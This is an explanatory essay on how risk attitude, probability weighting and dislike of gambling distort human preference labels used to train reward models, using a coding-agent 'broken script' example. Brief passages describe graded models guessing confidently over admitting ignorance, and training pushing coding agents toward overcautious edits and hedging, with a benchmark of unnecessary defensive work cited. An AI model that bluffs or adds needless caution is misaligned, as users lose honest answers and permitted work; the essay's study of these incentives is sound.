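# Measuring how much people value uncertain AI outputs without measuring their dislike of gambling

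## What does a preference label measure when the output is uncertain?

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants partly on human judgements. A person, called the labeller, reads two outputs a model produced for the same request and picks the better one. The recorded pick is a preference label. These labels influence how the finished system writes, how much it hedges and how large a change it attempts.

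Many outputs that labellers compare are uncertain, such as an answer that may be false or a plan that may fail. A labeller may reject the uncertain output because they place little value on its possible results or because they want to avoid the risk, and the label is the same in both cases.

### From a choice to a score

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. A language model can also provide the labels, which is far cheaper than using people, although Lambert notes that leading laboratories still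 treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The step from labels to scores rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

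The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that leads by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If seven labellers in ten prefer A, the best-fitting lead for that pair is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists know this formula as the binary logit model of choice.

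The resulting score is relative, because the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen. As Lambert stresses, it need not be correct. The score also omits most information about how strong the preference was. In early work at Anthropic, labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers then recorded only which answer the labeller preferred.

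*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. This is reasonable when each output has one known result. When outputs are uncertain, the ranking can depend on the labeller's attitude to risk, and no rescaling of the scores can correct for that.

### Outputs as gambles

The most familiar uncertain output is a factual answer that may be wrong. Labellers often cannot check it, so when they prefer it, they are partly betting that it is true.

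A hedge or a refusal to answer is the safe alternative to that bet. "I don't know" gives the user a modest but nearly certain result, since they learn little but don't come away with a false belief. The score for that result depends on who is grading. Most benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that "I don't know" then earns the same zero as a confident error. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also proves. This follows from the grading rule, and a human labeller can still rate an honest "I don't know" well above a false answer.

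Actions are uncertain in a more literal way. A coding agent edits and runs code on a user's behalf, and its edits can go wrong. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, gives a corrupted file and a new fault in untouched code as examples of the risks.

Decision theory treats all of these as gambles, or lotteries, which are options with several possible results, each with a probability. To compare gambles, we need the outcome value of each result, which is how good the result is once it has happened. Ranking the results is not enough, because outcome values must be on a scale where the size of the differences is meaningful.

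### The broken script

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a broken script. The script can end up worse than before, partly repaired or fully repaired, and a labeller who inspects the finished results would value them at 0, 65 and 100. The agent can make a cautious edit that is sure to produce the partial repair, or a risky edit that produces the full repair with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the script worse.

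The expected value of the risky edit is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Over a thousand such scripts, it would fully repair about 800 and damage about 200, for an average of 80 points, while the cautious edit would average 65. If the labeller had valued a partial repair at 85, the three results would rank in the same order, but the cautious edit would be the better choice.

Expected utility is the general form of this calculation. It multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds the products. Expected utility theory holds that people choose, or should choose, the option with the highest total. If we use the outcome values as utilities, the risky edit's total is 15 points higher.

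Yet a labeller may well choose the partial repair. Such caution is common in experiments with money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a 2002 study by Holt and Laury, in which participants went down a list of choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. Someone who cared only about the expected payoff would choose the safer gamble on the first four lines and the riskier one from the fifth. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse and kept choosing the safer gamble beyond the fourth line. Those percentages are for cash prizes and can't be applied to people judging code, but they make the labeller's choice unsurprising.

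Risk attitude is whatever makes a person rank a gamble above or below the probability-weighted average of its outcome values. One way to express it is the certainty equivalent, the sure result that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. If the labeller's certainty equivalent for the risky edit is 60, she is willing to give up 20 points of expected value to avoid the risk. She will pick the partial repair whenever her certainty equivalent for the risky edit is below 65.

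A standard gamble keeps the sure partial repair fixed and varies the chance that the risky edit fully repairs the script rather than making it worse, until the person is indifferent between the two options. Someone guided only by outcome values would be indifferent at 65%. The cautious labeller turns down the risky edit even at 80%, so her point of indifference must be higher.

### What the score then implies

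Consider a learning program that assumes expected utility and tries to work out the value of each result from the labels. Fix the worse script at 0 and the full repair at 100. If the labeller prefers the sure partial repair, its value v must satisfy:

v ≥ 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

The choice implies a value of at least 80, but the same labeller would value the finished partial repair at 65. The program has therefore counted at least 15 points of risk attitude as quality.

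Real labels are noisy, and noise can make the error larger. Suppose the chance of choosing A over B is σ(β(V(A) − V(B))), where V is the value of each option in points and β sets how closely choices follow those values. If β is, say, 0.05, labellers who went by expected value would choose the risky edit about 68% of the time. If 70% choose the partial repair instead, the fitted gap is 0.85 / 0.05, or about 17 points in its favour, which puts the partial repair at 97.

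At that figure, the program would reject an edit with a 95% chance of a full repair. The error also affects choices that involve no gamble. A guaranteed result that the labeller would value at 90, such as a complete repair that leaves the script a little slow, would rank below a partial repair. Training on these scores pushes the agent towards small, cautious edits. The same arithmetic applies when the choice is between a hedged answer and one that is probably right.

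Most reward models for language score the whole output rather than assigning values to separate results. From these labels, they would learn only that the cautious edit ranks above the risky one. That ranking accurately records what labellers chose, but developers would be wrong to read the score as a measure of how good the results are. Training favours the cautious edit however developers interpret the score.

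In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the problem in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each possible action 50 times to obtain its spread of results, then had simulated users compare actions. Some users followed expected utility, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight rare events and feel losses more strongly than gains. A learner that assumed expected utility did best with the expected-utility users. With the risk-sensitive users, it made clearly worse choices than a learner that allowed for risk sensitivity, and more labels did not eliminate the difference.

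Tung and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary because no human took part. Their measure also compares the learned choice of action with the simulated user's choice, which already reflects the user's attitude to risk. It therefore does not show directly that either learner recovered the right values for the results.

A figure above 80 for the partial repair may predict the labeller's next choice between similar gambles well, but it does not measure how good a partly repaired script is. One could still argue that 80 or more is the correct utility, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory derives utilities from choices between gambles. In that theory, a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. Lambert doubts that preference data meet these conditions, since the way an interface displays the options can change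 what people choose and preferences drift over time. Whether attitude to risk should count in training at all is also disputed.

### What a single label leaves open

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) observes that a person who takes a sure sum of money over a gamble may be averse to risk, have little use for the larger prize, or both. A labeller who picks the partial repair may place little value on what the gamble offers, weigh the odds unevenly, or dislike accepting a gamble at all. Her label is consistent with any one of these causes or any combination of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists risk aversion among the documented human biases that could affect labellers' judgements, but does not estimate how large this effect is.

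What a label measures also depends on when the labeller sees the risky edit. If she sees it as a proposal, she judges a gamble, but if she sees the script after the edit has run, she judges a single result that depends partly on luck. Labels collected after the run mostly measure how often the edit does better, not by how much. If she always prefers the better script, the risky edit wins 80% of these later comparisons, and it would still win 80% if the failure had erased the user's files.

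*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) simulated a related problem in ten tasks where a risky square gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. Some simulated labellers judged each recorded run by the reward it had collected, and others by how far its decisions fell short of the best available. Learning from judgements of the decisions gave near-optimal performance in all ten tasks under every reward setting. Learning from noisy judgements of the collected reward failed in all ten under one setting.

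The wording of the question may change what people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this with human participants in a task whose outcomes depended on chance. The labels moved in the intended directions, but the shift towards judging by expected return was not statistically significant.

### Two other problems that go by the same name

Researchers who work on reward models often use "uncertainty" to mean either disagreement or ambiguity in the human data, or the limits of what the reward model has learned. Both differ from the risk in a gamble, such as the chance that an edit breaks a script. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, separates the two meanings, and Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures both kinds of uncertainty and combines them.

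Labellers can disagree about outputs that carry no risk, for instance because half of them prefer a shorter explanation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, pooling their choices produces one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, not a neutral human preference. Differences in risk attitude can also cause disagreement. If the certainty equivalent of the risky edit is 75 for half the labellers and 50 for the other half, the vote on the script will split evenly, and a single score will describe neither group.

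The reward model's own uncertainty comes from learning on limited data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with identical settings and training data gave different scores to the same response. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring this uncertainty, describes a common method of training several models, taking their average as the score, and using the spread between them to set a range around it.

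More labels will usually narrow that band, but they will not correct the value of the partial repair, because every cautious label supports the same inflated figure. Ten reward models could all assign it the same wrong value. Some developers also subtract a penalty when the band is wide, to discourage the language model from producing outputs for which the reward model has little training data. This penalty can lower the score of an unfamiliar edit whose result is certain, and it does not change the score of a familiar gamble that labellers have already turned down.

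## How unevenly do people weigh probabilities?

Probability weighting means treating a stated probability p as if it were another number, w(p). For example, a labeller who values a full repair at 100 can read that the risky edit has an 80% chance of producing one, but choose as if the chance were nearer 60%. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed the leading account of probability weighting, cumulative prospect theory, from their earlier work and fitted it to choices about money.

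### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory replaces both the utilities and the probabilities in the expected utility formula. In this theory, people judge each result as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as their current position. They then multiply each result's value by a decision weight that can differ from its probability.

The value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted is:

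v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −λ × x^0.88, with λ = 2.25

The exponent is slightly below 1, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The factor λ measures loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. The median participant wanted a 50% chance of winning $202 to accept a 50% chance of losing $100.

The weighting function is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

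When γ is 1, w(p) equals p, and smaller values of γ bend that straight line into a curve. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ at 0.61, a 10% chance counts as about 19%, a 50% chance as 42%, and a 90% chance as 71%. Certainty still counts as 100%, so the curve climbs steeply near the end.

A gamble with one prize is worth w(p) × v(prize). When there are several possible gains, the weight on each is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better. For example, an edit might fully repair the script half the time, partly repair it 30% of the time and otherwise leave it worse. The full repair has weight w(0.5), or 0.42. The partial repair has weight w(0.8) − w(0.5), or about 0.19, although its probability is 0.3. This cumulative method removes a flaw in the original prospect theory, which weighted each probability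 separately and so could predict that a person would prefer a plainly worse option.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble beside seven sure amounts, then seven more closely spaced ones, and their choices determined the certainty equivalent, the sure amount they valued as much as the gamble. The median was $78 for a 95% chance of $100 and $14 for a 5% chance, which is nearly three times the expected value of the 5% gamble.

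People are therefore not always risk averse. When the chance of a gain was 50% or more, 88% of the students' choices were risk averse, but when it was 10% or less, 78% were risk seeking. The pattern reversed for losses, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of the combined pattern. Weighting can also make labels favour long shots. An edit that has a 10% chance of fully repairing a script, and otherwise makes it worse, has an expected value of 10 but would feel worth 19, which is more than a sure result worth 15.

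### The certainty effect

People give special weight to the step from very likely to certain. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with 156 money managers, who made two choices about the next day's change in the Dow Jones index.

In the first choice, the managers could take either $25,000 for certain or a bet that paid $75,000 if the change exceeded 35 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $25,000 if it was below 30. Sixty-eight percent of the managers took the certain $25,000.

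The second choice was identical except that neither option paid anything when the change was below 30. This removed the same $25,000 from both options in the same circumstances, so under expected utility theory nobody should have switched. Yet 77% chose the gamble on $75,000. Fifty-three percent of the managers violated expected utility theory by taking the sure money in the first choice and the gamble on the larger prize in the second.

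A version with 98 Stanford students and bets on a football game gave much the same result, with 46% making the inconsistent pair of choices. The experimenters paid a randomly chosen tenth of the students according to one of their answers, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the money being imaginary.

Like the certain $25,000, the cautious edit to the script has the advantage of a guaranteed result. The risky edit's chance of success falls in the range of probabilities that people discount most.

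### The broken script with weighted odds

The script's results, 0, 65 and 100, are already outcome values, so there is no need to bend them again with the exponent of 0.88. If a worse script is the reference point, everything else is a gain and only the weighting matters:

w(0.8) × 100 ≈ 0.61 × 100 = 61

The risky edit has an expected value of 80, but it feels worth only 61 to the labeller, who therefore picks the partial repair, worth 65. The labeller does this despite agreeing with the developers about every result.

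Because of this distortion, a standard gamble would give the wrong value for the partial repair. The labeller is indifferent when w(p) × 100 equals 65. Since w(0.85) is about 0.65, she names a chance of about 85%, and an analyst who assumes expected utility records the partial repair as worth 85 instead of 65. The size and direction of the error depend on how much the result is worth. The same method would put a result worth 50 at about 65, and a result worth 10 at only 3.

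Loss aversion can make the risky edit look worse still. Suppose the labeller thinks of the partial repair as already hers, perhaps because it appears first on the screen. A full repair is then a gain of 35 and a worse script is a loss of 65. The expected change is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 65, or +15. With the 1992 medians and linear values, the risky edit feels like:

0.607 × 35 − 2.25 × 0.257 × 65 ≈ 21 − 38 ≈ −16

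where 0.257 is the weight of a 20% chance of loss and the total is rounded at the end. She would now need a chance of about 90% before she gave up the partial repair, and a standard gamble would record it at 90.

These figures are worked examples, not measurements of labellers. They apply medians from a small group of students choosing between sums of money to judgements of code. Even the students' answers were inconsistent, with an average correlation of only 0.55 when they valued the same gamble in different sessions.

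### Different questions, different values

People's answers to questions about gambles depend on the wording as well as on how they weigh probabilities, so knowing the curve w(p) isn't enough to work out from those answers how much they value the outcomes.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this in four experiments. They asked people for a certainty equivalent and then gave them a related standard gamble, or asked in the reverse order. Suppose our labeller says that a sure 61 is as good as the risky edit at 80%. If we later fix the sure 61 and ask what chance would make the risky edit equally good, she should say 80%. Expected utility and probability weighting both predict this, because the two questions describe the same comparison.

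The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments. Hershey and Schoemaker found that a shift in the reference point could produce the pattern, while random error, anchoring, regret and the other explanations they considered could not do so alone. When the question fixes a sure amount, people may treat that amount as theirs and see the gamble as a possible gain or loss from it. Based on the 1992 medians, the labeller would demand a chance of about 88% instead of 80% if she treated the sure 61 as hers.

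Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, found that students' measured risk aversion differed greatly depending on whether the gamble or the sure amount was fixed. Of 136 students, one group saw a fixed gamble, such as an even chance of $30 or nothing, beside a rising list of sure amounts. The other group saw a fixed sure amount, such as $10, beside a rising chance of $30. The students facing a fixed gamble were close to risk neutral, while those facing a fixed sure amount were three to four times as likely to be risk averse. A second study, which asked the same people both kinds of question, also found this difference.

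Sprenger explains this with a model in which people compare what they get with what they expected. Someone who already expects a gamble is used to the chance of the bad result, and in the model she will swap the gamble for a sure amount equal to its expected value, however loss averse she is. Someone who expects the sure amount sees the bad result as a new loss. For the script, with λ at 2.25 and no probability weighting, the model predicts that the labeller will need a 75% chance of success before she gives up the partial repair for the risky edit. That is above 65% but below the 80% on offer, so this kind of loss aversion alone would not make her refuse the risky edit.

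Health economists face the same problem, because they often use standard gambles to decide how much a treatment is worth. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) valued two health states with five kinds of question. The 65 participants, all economics students, answered one kind per session, with at least a week between sessions. State A involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain and moderate anxiety.

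The table gives the median answers for 24 years in state A. In every gamble, the bad result was death. The implied values are on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). They are calculated from the medians, assuming expected utility and equal value for each year of life.

| What the student adjusted | Median answer | Implied value of state A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 healthy years, against a sure 24 years in state A (standard gamble) | 68% | 0.68 |
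| Sure years in state A, against a gamble on 24 healthy years | 27 years | 0.60 |
| Healthy years in the gamble, against a sure 24 years in state A | 28 years | 0.79 |
| Chance of 24 healthy years, against a 35% chance of 24 years in state A | 17% | 0.49 |
| Healthy years at a 35% chance, against a 35% chance of 24 years in state A | 11 years | 0.46 |

The gamble in the second and third questions used the chance that each student had given in the first. The three questions that offered something certain produced the three highest values, as we would expect if people give extra weight to certainty. The value of state A ranged from 0.46 to 0.79 depending on the question, and this difference of 0.33 is larger than the script example's error of 20 points on a scale of 100.

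Prospect theory accounts for some of this spread. Under expected utility, between six and nine of the ten possible pairs of questions gave significantly different values, depending on the health state and the number of years. After Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers, between one and four pairs still differed. Some of the improvement was inevitable, since they chose the parameters to bring the five questions' values together.

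The fitted curves were also less curved than the one from 1992. For 24 years in state A, γ was 0.79 for gains and 0.80 for losses, and λ was 2. With these values, the risky edit would feel worth 73 if the labeller's reference point were a worse script, so she would accept it. A standard gamble would record the partial repair at about 71, not 85. If her reference point were the partial repair, the risky edit would feel like −6, and she would still reject it. Whether she rejects the edit with these values therefore depends on loss aversion, which in turn depends on her reference point.

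### When people learn the odds from experience

In all these experiments, participants read the probabilities. A labeller who has watched the agent edit scripts for a month has learned them from examples instead. People who learn this way tend to choose as if they give rare events less weight than people who read the probabilities do. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

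Part of the reason is that people often don't see rare events in a small sample. If an edit erases the user's files 5% of the time, someone who watches ten runs has a 60% chance of never seeing it happen (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Most people will therefore have seen no reason to worry about it, while the minority who do see it will overestimate the risk. The effect can be stronger when people rely mainly on their memory of the most recent runs.

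Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and note that people may greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it.

The two ways of learning about an edit's risk could therefore lead to opposite errors. A labeller may be too cautious if she is told that an edit has a 5% chance of erasing files, but approve the same edit too readily after seeing it run ten times without a problem. A label collected in one setting therefore poorly predicts what she would choose in the other.

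### Is it risk or difficulty?

Some economists doubt that the weighting curve describes an attitude to risk. People who find it hard to work out what a gamble is worth may settle on an answer near the middle. They would then underweight a 90% chance and overweight a 10% chance, which is the pattern in the curve.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by comparing lotteries with risk-free payments that require the same arithmetic. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box drawn at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount was a mistake.

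Participants nevertheless undervalued and overvalued the mirrors in the same pattern as the lotteries, and about as strongly. They also appeared loss-averse when they could not lose money. Those who made larger errors with mirrors showed stronger distortions with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes in valuing complicated objects, and that policy should not treat those mistakes as tastes.

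A mirror of the risky edit would be a batch of 100 scripts in which exactly 80 are fully repaired and 20 end up worse. If the labeller values that batch at 61 points per script, she is having trouble with averaging rather than showing a dislike of risk.

In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data and replied that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn summarised their case on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant priced mirrors at their exact value and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. Across all participants, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

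Simonsohn argues that careless answers produce the same pattern as prospect theory. Random answers on a scale from $0 to $25 average $12.50, which is far above the expected value of a 10% chance of $25 ($2.50) and far below that of a 90% chance ($22.50).

Oprea replies that he never claimed people treat lotteries and mirrors identically. He also objects to the critics' use of medians, because a median can hide the direction of people's mistakes when many others give the exact answer. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, he still finds that mistakes about mirrors lean strongly toward the classic pattern. Simonsohn (2025) defends the median in *"Complexity" 2*.

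The critics have the stronger case against the original claim of equal strength, because the equality weakens among participants who understood the task. Oprea's lopsided errors still matter, since random answers alone would not explain why careful participants also err in that direction. A labeller reading two long code edits may be more like the confused majority than like the quarter who made no errors.

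*Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026) offers more evidence that difficulty distorts valuations, from an experiment without mirrors. Shubatt and Yang asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries with equal expected values. One pair was a 16% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $24. When participants named the sum of money that, at a 20% chance, would be worth as much to them as each lottery, most valued the $24 lottery more highly. When they instead named the chance of winning $30 that would be worth as much, most valued the $30 lottery more highly. Across the full set of pairs, two other formats produced different rankings again.

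Ordinary random error would make a ranking less precise, but it should not reverse it whenever the format changes. In Shubatt and Yang's model, people have only a vague sense of how a lottery compares with each price on the list, and their answers shift towards the prices they find hardest to compare with it. Those prices differ between formats, so the bias does too. In two of the experiment's formats, though, one lottery in each pair was already in the same form as the prices, so the researchers filled in its value without asking, which left room for error only in the other lottery's value. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that shifting reference points could also explain some of the reversals.

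Most of this dispute concerns valuations, in which people pick a number or a row on a list. The distortion may be smaller when labellers choose directly between two outputs. Shubatt and Yang cite recent studies in which the classic pattern was weaker in direct choices. Careless answers also affect direct choices differently, because a labeller who clicks at random picks each edit half the time. Random clicking alone therefore cannot explain a 70% majority for the partial repair.

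People still favor certainty when they make direct choices, and a probability weighting curve may not be needed to explain why. *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) asked people to compare gambles with other gambles and varied how close one of them came to a sure thing. Expected utility described the choices well when that gamble was far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants. Andreoni and Sprenger reject the weighting curve as an explanation, so some people may simply dislike giving up a sure thing, whatever the odds.

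## Does accepting a gamble carry a cost of its own?

A labeller could weigh every probability correctly and still turn down the risky edit, simply because she would rather not gamble. Economists have discussed this possibility for more than a century under the name "utility of gambling", which covers the thrill of a bet as well as the discomfort of one. In the simplest version, every gamble loses a fixed amount k, the gamble cost, and sure results lose nothing:

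value of a gamble = expected value − k

value of a sure result = its outcome value

Probability weighting changes gradually with the odds, whereas k applies in full as soon as there is any risk. With k at 20, a guaranteed full repair is worth 100 to the labeller, but a 99.9% chance of a full repair is worth only 79.9.

### The same answer from another cause

When k is 20, the risky edit falls from 80 to 60, so the labeller picks the partial repair, worth 65. In a standard gamble, she is indifferent when:

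100p − 20 = 65, so p = 85%

An analyst who assumes expected utility therefore records the partial repair as worth 85. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve, the answer was also 85, and the value of the risky edit was 61. Neither the labeller's choice nor her answer to this standard gamble would show which cause was responsible.

Asking her about other results could show whether a fixed cost or a weighting curve better explains her answers. The fixed cost adds 20 to each recorded value, so a result worth 10 would be recorded as 30, while the weighting curve would put it at 3. For a result worth 90, the weighting curve predicts that she would accept a gamble with about a 99% chance of full repair. With the fixed cost, she would refuse every gamble on offer, because even a near-certain full repair is worth less than 80 to her after the fixed cost.

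A fixed cost also can't explain the appeal of long shots. It lowers the value of every gamble, yet the students in the 1992 experiment priced a 5% chance of $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5. If people do have a gamble cost, some of them must also weight probabilities unevenly.

### Refusing a free improvement

*The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) presents a more general model, in which people judge gambles by expected utility with one utility function and sure results with another. The gap between the two functions can vary from result to result, and a fixed k is the special case where it doesn't. Fishburn (1980) started instead from a penalty attached to the gamble, but Diecidue and colleagues show that his other assumptions make his model a special case of theirs.

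The model departs from expected utility only when one of the options is certain. That can explain why the money managers took a sure $25,000 but switched to the larger prize when neither option was certain. The cost of accepting a gamble counted against only the larger prize in their first choice, but it applied equally to both options in the second, so it no longer affected which one they preferred.

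But such a model violates dominance, the principle that people should not turn down an option that can only match or improve on the alternative. Suppose a third edit guarantees the partial repair and has an even chance of completing it. Its expected value is 82.5, but subtracting the gamble cost of 20 leaves 62.5, so the labeller prefers the plain partial repair at 65. Under this model, she would refuse the third edit unless its chance of a full repair exceeded 57% (20/35).

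A smaller k would not solve the problem. A chance p of completing the repair adds 35p to the expected value, and for any k above zero, 35p is less than k when p is small enough. Diecidue and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, dominance holds only if people value sure results and gambles with the same utility function, which reduces the model to ordinary expected utility. The proof also extends to most theories that add probability weighting. They conclude that the model may describe how people choose but is not a guide to how they should choose.

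The violation also occurs when people enjoy gambling. Diecidue and colleagues note that roulette players sometimes put the same stake on odd and on even. They break even on 36 of the 37 numbers and lose both stakes on zero, so they would do better to keep their money. If playing is worth $1 to them, they will still prefer to bet as long as each stake is below $18.50, because the expected loss is then less than $1.

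Diecidue and colleagues expect people to take the better option when dominance is obvious. People's choices can then form a cycle. With k at 20, the labeller prefers the sure partial repair (65) to an edit with an 84% chance of a full repair and otherwise a worse script (64 after subtracting k). She prefers that edit to the one that guarantees a partial repair and may complete it, since k is subtracted from both and their expected values are 84 and 82.5. But when she compares the guaranteed edit with the plain partial repair, she sees that it can't be worse and picks it. A reward model that gives each output a single score cannot reproduce all three choices.

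A gamble may also involve practical inconveniences that make it reasonable to refuse. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* gives the example of a contract that someone must sign before a gamble but not before a sure payment. Having to check whether the risky edit worked is a similar inconvenience for a user. Developers would want to account for this checking when they value the edit's results, because it is part of what the user gets.

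### Gambles priced below their worst result

Gneezy, List and Wu, in *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006), reported that people undervalue gambles as these models predict. One group named the most they would pay for a $50 bookstore gift certificate. Another group priced a lottery ticket that paid either a $50 or a $100 certificate with equal probability. Moon (2015), in *Paying for What You'll Like?*, gives the averages as about $38 for the certificate and $28 for the ticket. Another comparison from the same research produced $26.10 and $16.12. The effect also appeared when people chose between the offer and $25 in cash.

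Neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory allows this result, because in both, a gamble between two gains is worth between the lower gain and the higher one. A cost of accepting the gamble can push its value below both gains. To bring the ticket down to $28, that cost would have to be at least $10, or about $29 if people value the $100 certificate twice as much as the $50 one.

In *Why are lotteries valued less* (2012), Newman and Mochon found that people valued a lottery below its worst outcome even when both possible prizes were $50 gift certificates, each for a different bookstore. People were also willing to pay less for a coach air ticket with a 50% chance of an upgrade to first class than for the coach ticket alone. These results are consistent with people valuing any gamble less because it is a gamble, however little is at stake.

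The effect of the odds is harder to reconcile with a fixed cost. If k is the same for every gamble, the ticket should look worst when the $100 certificate is very unlikely, because almost nothing then offsets the cost. Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009), in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, point out that Gneezy and colleagues found the effect only when the chances were equal or close to it, such as 60% and 40%. With a 1% chance of the larger certificate, people paid more than the expected value. In a later auction experiment by Sonsino, the effect became more common as the better prize became less likely. That fits a fixed cost better, but only 27% of participants ever bid less for a gamble than for either of its prizes.

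### Did people misunderstand the offer?

Someone could read the lottery ticket as offering two separate chances, one at each certificate. On that reading, the ticket would have a 25% chance of winning nothing, so a low price would be sensible.

In 2009, Keren and Willemsen tested whether participants understood the gamble. Only 29% to 43% passed a comprehension test when the gamble was described purely in words, as in the original study, compared with 69% to 87% when the description used a coin flip or a spinning wheel. The uncertainty effect seemed to occur only among those who failed the test.

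Simonsohn's *Direct-Risk-Aversion* (2008) attributes the low lottery valuations to a genuine dislike of uncertainty. Simonsohn replied that the comprehension question was confusing and that removing people from only the lottery group would bias the comparison. When he instead asked for the lowest amount the lottery could pay, 92% answered correctly and nobody said zero. Rydval and colleagues answered that this experiment didn't ask people to price the $50 certificate alone, so it couldn't show directly whether people who understood the lottery still undervalued it.

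In one experiment, students in Prague watched the experimenter put two certificates into a bag, one worth twice as much as the other, and then priced the chance to draw one. With real money at stake, they offered an average of 84% of the lower-value certificate's face value. A separate group offered 63% of face value for the lower-value certificate itself, so the uncertainty effect disappeared.

Moon notes that these students answered yes or no to a list of prices, and that Simonsohn had found in unpublished work that such lists remove the effect. The list can't be the whole explanation, because Rydval and colleagues also ran a hypothetical version in which students named their own price, and they still priced the draw above the lower certificate. The averages were 88% and 69%, although only 41 students took part. In an earlier test with the verbal format, rewording the original instructions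 raised the average price of the gamble from 90% to 111% of the lower certificate's value.

More recent surveys suggest that wording matters a great deal. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, offered people a choice between $25 in cash and an Amazon gift card. When the card was worth $50, 36.5% took the cash. When it was worth either $50 or $100, 61.5% took the cash. Adding a sentence that guaranteed a card worth at least $50 lowered this to 44.7%. The added sentence removed two thirds of the effect, and the remaining 8-point gap is small enough to be chance.

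In a second survey, 24% took the cash over the $50 card and 40% took it over the gamble. The 40% fell to 21% when the researchers described the gamble as one in which 50 of every 100 players win a $50 card and the other 50 win a $100 card. When people chose a real bonus, 64% took 25 cents over a 50-cent card, but only 48% took it over a card worth either 50 cents or a dollar. Real payment may not be what removed the dislike of the gamble, because that version also described it as a coin toss and involved very small sums.

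### Adding the oddity without the risk

Even people who understand the offer may wonder why anyone is making it. Mislavsky and Simonsohn, in *When Risk is Weird* (2018), argue that people pay less when a purchase has an unexplained feature. If a restaurant charged customers to open a box containing their lunch, the customers might suspect something was wrong with the food. A vending machine's door probably wouldn't make them suspicious, because they know why the food is behind it.

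Earlier experiments compared an ordinary purchase with one that was both risky and unexplained. Mislavsky and Simonsohn added a purchase that was unexplained but not risky. In their first study, some of the 603 participants priced $50 gift cards for Walmart and Target. Others imagined paying to open a locked box containing both cards and then taking one. For some of these participants, the cards were labeled with the stores' names, so they could choose between them. For the rest, the cards were unmarked.

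Two similar studies followed, one of which replaced the box with a token that people could exchange for a card. Across the three studies, people offered an average of $28.39 for the unexplained purchase when it carried no risk and $25.60 when it did. They offered an average of about $39 for the less valued card when buying it outright. The box or token alone accounted for two thirds to three quarters of the uncertainty effect.

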